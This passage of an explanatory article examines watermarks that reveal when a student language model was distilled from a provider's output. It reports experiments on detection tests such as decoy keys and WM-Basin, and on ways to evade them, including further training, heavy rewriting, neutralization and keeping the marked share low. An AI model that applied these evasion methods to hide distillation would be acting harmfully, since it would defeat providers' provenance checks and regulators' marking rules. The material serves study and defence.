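Further training can also hide a watermark, and the distiller doesn't need to estimate the watermark first. Chang and colleagues trained students that had already learned from the watermarked teacher on 1,900 unmarked solutions to coding and science problems. Their test then flagged only 3 to 6% of these students, about as many as expected by chance. GSM8K scores rose by 1 to 5 points, while scores on Math-500, a harder test, fell by 1 to 4. Pan and colleagues did not test this method, but many developers would do such training even if they weren't trying to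 hide a watermark, because they train their models on more than one kind of material.

### Published weights

WN changes the student's output but not its weights. If the distiller offers the model only through a chat window or a paid API, customers and anyone testing for the watermark see only corrected text. If it publishes the weights, anyone can run the model without the correction, and the watermark is as easy to detect as if WN had never been applied. WN is therefore less useful to developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, which have published the weights of many models.

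Rewriting the teacher's solutions before training keeps some of the watermark out of the student's weights, and heavier rewriting keeps out more. Chang and colleagues ran an open-weight test on students trained on moderately rewritten solutions. The detection rate was 53–55% when they fed the students the teacher's original solutions and 87–100% when they fed them the rewritten ones. After aggressive rewriting, those rates fell to 5–10% and 33–55%.

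They conclude that moderate rewriting leaves the watermark in the weights. A provider would struggle to use this, because only the distiller has the rewritten solutions. The higher figures may also partly reflect memorisation of the training text. Chang and colleagues warn, in their experiment on further training, that the same kind of test shows that a student has memorised its training text, not that the watermark survives in the weights.

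### Limitations and the proposed defence

Besides the single teacher, Pan and colleagues list as limitations their two small students, the fixed amount of training data and the focus on English tasks. Their three benchmarks also may not reflect performance on specialised work. It is therefore unclear how WN would perform on a large commercial model, where the student might learn subtler preferences from more training text, but the distiller might also have more material for estimating them.

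As a defence, the study proposes that providers use a wider variety of token-level watermarks, so that distillers find it harder to identify and target any one of them. The proposal favours token-level methods because the alternatives make users wait instead of seeing each word as the model produces it. Some of these alternatives generate whole sentences and reject those that don't fit the watermark, and others add the mark after the text is finished.

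Using a variety of watermarks may not help much on its own, because UP makes no use of the watermark's design, and TP and WN worked even when the distiller didn't know which watermark the teacher used. To defeat them, a new watermark would have to depend on something other than the last few tokens and still be learnable by the student. These requirements conflict, because a short, fixed pattern is easy both for a student to learn and for a distiller to estimate.

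*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, a later paper, describes a watermark that relies on the student learning a telltale response to a secret trigger, rather than on the choice of tokens. A second model writes the association into 10% of the teacher's answers. With 20 queries, the test detected the watermark in at least 99% of trials on each of three students, with false alarms in at most 2%. Paraphrasing the answers before training lowered the students' accuracy and made the watermark easier to detect, possibly because it reinforced the association. But the paraphraser was Parrot, which dates from 2021, and the distiller did not know what the watermark looked like. A current language model might do less harm to the students, as one did for Chang and colleagues, and a distiller who suspected a trigger could search for it.

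*Asking Back* (2026) puts the watermark in how the model interacts with its user. It separates the loss that paraphrasing causes in the teacher's watermark from the further loss in the student. Most students kept the watermark no better than the teacher did, so a watermark that paraphrasing weakens in the teacher will usually be at least as weak in the student.

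## Proof: what a test of a suspect model can show

A provider that accuses a rival of copying its model needs a test that is as reliable on innocent models as on copies. On unmarked text, a sound test gives p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a median of 0.5. The SynthID-Text test that Pan and colleagues used at n = 1 instead gave median p-values close to 1 on unmarked text.

That error happened to favour the suspect. If a second key swapped every 0 and 1, the same text would have a p-value of 0.033 at 1,000 tokens and 0.001 at 3,000. By the square-root law, the p-value at 30,000 tokens would be about 10⁻²², giving the provider seemingly overwhelming evidence against a developer that had copied nothing.

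### How unmarked text can look marked

The standard formula assumes that tokens are independent. With n = 1, however, the result depends heavily on whether a few common words happened to get high or low values. Testing more text doesn't help, because it contains the same words in much the same proportions.

Wider windows spread this luck over many more token sequences, but common phrases still recur. For MinHash at n = 3, where only one of the two preceding tokens counts, the p-value for unmarked text rose from 0.79 at 100,000 tokens to 0.997 at a million.

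Repetition also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. If a model ends every answer with the same stock sentence, the formula counts the identical score from each copy as new evidence. If every scored combination of tokens occurred r times, the true standard deviation would be √r times the one in the formula. With r = 4, about 12% of unmarked texts would have a p-value below 0.01.

The usual remedy is to score each combination only once. Fernandez, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?*, warn that this may not be enough, because ordinary language favours some combinations over others. They therefore also tried 50 keys on unmarked text for each watermark and tokenizer, and kept the key whose p-values were closest to an even spread. They then checked the chosen keys' false positive rates on 1.5 million Wikipedia documents.

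Pan and colleagues count every token in their formulas, including repeats, so their most extreme p-values overstate the evidence. Their finding that students inherit watermarks doesn't depend on those exact values, because they ran the same test on unmarked text and saw nothing comparable.

Removing repeats also weakens the test, because a student's bias is strongest after the most frequent sequences and the test now counts each of those combinations only once. Chang and colleagues found that the token test of Sander and colleagues, which removes repeats, worked best on up to about half a million tokens and got worse with more. An examiner who removes repeats therefore can't rely on the square-root law or assume that more text will make up for a faint watermark.

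Decoy keys offer another safeguard. The provider draws, say, 999 extra keys in the same way as the real one but never uses them in its service. It then scores the suspect against all 1,000. If the suspect never trained on marked text, the real key is equally likely to take any rank, which gives a p-value without any assumptions about how language behaves:

p = (1 + number of decoys that score at least as high as the real key) / 1,000

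### Testing with the training text

Pan and colleagues found no detectable watermark at a window size of n = 4, even in a million tokens of Llama-7b's output. *TextSeal*, which researchers at Meta published in May 2026, reports strong inheritance at the same window size, but with a test that uses far more information.

The teacher, a DeepSeek model with 14 billion parameters, generated step-by-step solutions to 5,000 maths problems. The researchers discarded unfinished, repetitive and wrong solutions and trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on the rest, about 2,000 to 2,400 for each watermark. They compared SynthID-Text with two related watermarks. In Gumbel-max, the key gives every token a random number, and the software picks the token with the best combination of random number and probability. TextSeal, the researchers' own watermark, switches between two keys so that the same prompt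 can produce different answers.

The researchers then ran Sander and colleagues' open-weight test on the solutions the student had trained on. Removing repeats left 1.4 to 2.2 million predictions for each watermark. The p-value was about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ for SynthID-Text and 10⁻²⁵ for Gumbel-max. For TextSeal, the paper gives 10⁻³⁶ in one place and 10⁻¹¹⁰ in another, though either would be overwhelming evidence. TextSeal's test gives more weight to positions where several tokens were plausible, which helps lower its p-values.

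An examiner needs the suspect's weights and its training text to run this test. When Chang and colleagues replaced the training text with unseen material in their experiment on further training, the share of students that an open-weight test detected fell by 41 to 87 percentage points. The test is therefore most useful when a provider has kept its logs, has identified the accounts behind a campaign, and suspects a developer that publishes its weights.

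### Testing from the suspect's answers alone

The token test of Sander and colleagues scores only positions where the suspect repeats a sequence from the teacher's marked text. Chang and colleagues, also at Meta, looked for a signal that builds up over the whole answer. They began by comparing the weights of two students whose training differed only in whether the teacher's text carried a watermark. Both students' weights had shifted in a common direction as they learned the task, but the marked student's weights had also shifted in a direction specific to the watermark key. Moving the marked student's weights slightly along the key-specific direction erased the watermark, while moving them much further along the common direction left it detectable. Chang and colleagues call the region around the marked student a "watermark basin".

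Someone who sees only a model's answers can't measure its weights. Their test, WM-Basin, instead works out how those answers would change a different model:

1. The examiner collects the suspect's answers to 1,900 prompts, about a million tokens after trimming. The teacher answers 512 other prompts under the real key and again under each of 999 decoys.
2. A small model that has never seen the watermark, called the probe, processes all the answers. For each answer, the software computes a gradient, the direction in which the probe's parameters would have to change to make that answer more likely. It then averages the gradients for the suspect and for each key.
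3. These averages look much alike, because all the answers solve maths problems in a similar format. The software finds the 100 main directions in which the gradients of 43 public models vary, and removes them from every average.
4. The software measures how closely the rest of the suspect's gradient aligns with the rest of each key's gradient. The p-value comes from the real key's rank among the 1,000.

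At a 0.1% false positive rate, WM-Basin detected 79% of the 1,200 students at n = 2, 66% at n = 3 and 45% at n = 4. The token test detected 29%, 12% and 1.3%, respectively. In a smaller experiment with SynthID-Text at n = 4, WM-Basin detected 78% of 50 students and the token test detected 4%.

Chang and colleagues say that WM-Basin mostly misses students that failed to learn the task, so a distiller can escape detection only by giving up the ability they wanted. But in their own results, students based on Qwen3-8B-Base solved 87% of the GSM8K maths problems at n = 4, and WM-Basin detected only 24% of these students. With Gemma-2-2B, the token test detected 88% of students at n = 2, while WM-Basin detected 7%, although those students had learned little maths.

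In the most useful check for false accusations, WM-Basin flagged none of 50 students trained only on unmarked text from the same teacher. These students resembled the marked students in everything but the watermark. However, a sample of 50 is too small to confirm a false positive rate of 0.1%.

The false positive rate also depends on the key. Decoy keys guarantee the rate only on average over all the keys a provider might have drawn, but the provider uses just one. Chang and colleagues checked each of their 1,000 keys against the 43 public models at three sampling temperatures. At a nominal rate of 5%, the median key gave 4.3% false positives, but a tenth of the keys gave about 10% or more and the worst gave 23 to 26%. With so few models, chance alone could push the worst key to about 13.5%. A provider should screen its key before using it, because it can't change the watermark in text it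 has already sent to customers.

WM-Basin also depends on testing the model in the subject it was distilled for. When Chang and colleagues tested the student models trained on maths with new problems from the same collection, the detection rate was 83 to 100% at a 1% false positive rate, depending on window size. It was at most 5% on coding prompts and at most 1% on ordinary chat. An examiner therefore has to guess which subject the distiller wanted, and a negative result in one subject doesn't rule out distillation in others.

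The share of marked training data matters even more. At n = 4, WM-Basin did no better than chance when at most 10% of the solutions carried the watermark, and it exceeded 90% detection only when three quarters did. A distiller that draws on many teachers could easily keep each teacher's share below that level.

The test takes a modest amount of compute for a large provider. Preparing the 1,000 keys took about 450 GPU-hours, and testing each suspect took about 1.6 more. But with 999 decoys, the p-value can't be lower than 0.001. If a court required a p-value of one in a million, the provider would need about a million keys, which would take about 450,000 GPU-hours to prepare at the same rate.

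### After compression and further training

Developers often compress a model before releasing it. Storing the weights as 8-bit numbers or deleting the smallest 10% of them lowered WM-Basin's detection rate by at most three points. Heavier compression hid the watermark better in some cases, but also made the students much worse at maths.

The watermark also survived reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and software rewards correct results. WM-Basin still detected every student at a 5% false positive rate after training on maths, logic puzzles or instruction following. But each experiment used only 10 to 20 students, and the training changed their weights at most about a tenth as much as further training on written solutions did, so these results are weak evidence about the long reinforcement learning runs of large developers.

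Further training on unmarked solutions hid the watermark much more effectively, whether or not the solutions covered coding and science. After the students trained on 1,206 maths solutions in eight languages, WM-Basin detected 21 to 33% of the students at a 5% false positive rate, and their GSM8K scores rose by 5 to 7 points.

The token test held up better here. At n = 2, it detected 39% of the students after the coding and science training, compared with 3% for WM-Basin. After the multilingual training, the figures were 63% and 33%. An examiner should probably run both tests, but with a stricter threshold, because each test adds a chance of a false alarm.

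Chang and colleagues tested untargeted rewriting (UP) but not the other removal methods from 2025, targeted rewriting (TP) and neutralization (WN). A more sensitive test might detect the residue that WN sometimes leaves, but the residue may be too faint. In the clearest case, it was about an eighth of the original bias, roughly what a student model might pick up if an eighth of its training data were watermarked. WM-Basin performed poorly when the watermarked share was close to that, although with a wider window.

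### The watermarks in Claude and Gemini

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers to mark AI-generated text so that software can detect it. This gives them a legal reason to watermark text even if they aren't worried about distillation. According to Monash Lens' *It’s not cheating, it’s quiet efficiency*, Anthropic was the first major AI lab to implement the rule.

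Anthropic's version of SynthID-Text now covers many older Claude models as well as new ones, according to the company's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. The watermark applies worldwide, both on Anthropic's own API and through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. However, six older models may not reliably produce watermarked text if the customer changes sampling settings such as temperature. The exchanges behind Anthropic's accusations of February 2026 predate the watermark, so a test for it can't settle those cases.

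Both *TextSeal* and Pan et al. mention that Gemini uses SynthID-Text, but neither gives the window size. Anthropic's explanations don't give an exact window size for Claude's watermark. Outsiders therefore can't tell from these accounts how easily a student model would inherit either watermark.

Anthropic doesn't mention distillation in either explanation. Pan and colleagues cite Gemini as an example of the growing use of traceable watermarks, but they don't quote Google as saying it uses the watermark to catch distillers.

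A watermark that meets the EU's requirement may be poorly suited to catching distillers. Anthropic says that code generally carries less of the watermark than other text, because often only one token is correct. A student model trained mainly on the teacher's code would therefore pick up less of the watermark.

Hidden reasoning poses another problem. Both Meta papers trained students on the teacher's full reasoning, but commercial providers have begun to withhold their models' reasoning, as Chang and colleagues note. They cite research in which another model expanded answers and short summaries into new reasoning that was nearly as useful for training. Most of the training text would then come from that other model and wouldn't carry the provider's watermark.

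A distiller with access to the detector could check whether its watermark removal had worked before releasing the student model. The distiller in Pan and colleagues' study had no detector. Anthropic currently offers its detector to regulators, researchers and other eligible organisations, and plans to widen access.

### Where the marked text came from

A positive test shows that a model was trained on text with the provider's watermark, but not that the developer got that text from the provider's service or broke its terms. Anthropic says the watermark stays in text that people copy and paste elsewhere. A developer that collects web pages for training will therefore pick up some marked articles, forum posts and code comments. It might also use a public dataset without knowing that Claude wrote part of it, or train on the output of another model that had inherited the watermark.

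Chang and colleagues argue that a model's output can come to depend on the key only through distillation. That is true in their experiments, where only the students had access to marked text, but it won't hold once millions of people have spread marked text across the web. Decoy keys don't solve this problem, because the web contains text marked with the real key and none marked with the decoys.

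A strong signal in one commercially valuable subject would suggest deliberate collection, because WM-Basin needed a large share of marked text at n = 4 and ordinary web data would probably contain much less. But Chang and colleagues varied the share within a set of only 1,900 solutions. A small share of a web-scale dataset could contain billions of marked tokens, and their experiment doesn't show how much of the watermark a model would inherit from them.

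An examiner could compare the suspect model with others trained on web data from the same period. If those models all showed a faint watermark, only a clearly stronger one would count against the suspect. This comparison will become more important as watermarked text accumulates online and models trained without it become outdated.

A provider could also use a separate key to watermark text for accounts it already suspects. Text from the open web would rarely carry that watermark, so finding traces of it in a model would point to those accounts. However, Anthropic has told customers that neither the watermark nor its key reveals anything about a user or organisation, which would be hard to reconcile with reserving a key for particular accounts. Without a separate key, the provider needs other evidence, such as account records, to connect the marked text to its service.

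### Marks outside token choice

Other marks would leave different evidence. A secret trigger that a provider writes into its reasoning traces gives an examiner a specific response to look for, and unused triggers can serve as decoys. Conversational habits are harder to attribute, because unrelated models may share them. Either kind of mark could also reach a developer through the open web. Chang and colleagues point out that a student model can learn from a teacher model's feedback as well as its text. If the teacher only grades the student's answers, the student never trains on the teacher's text, so it can't inherit a token watermark. The provider would have to put the mark in the scores, for instance by slightly favouring answers with a harmless feature known only to the provider.
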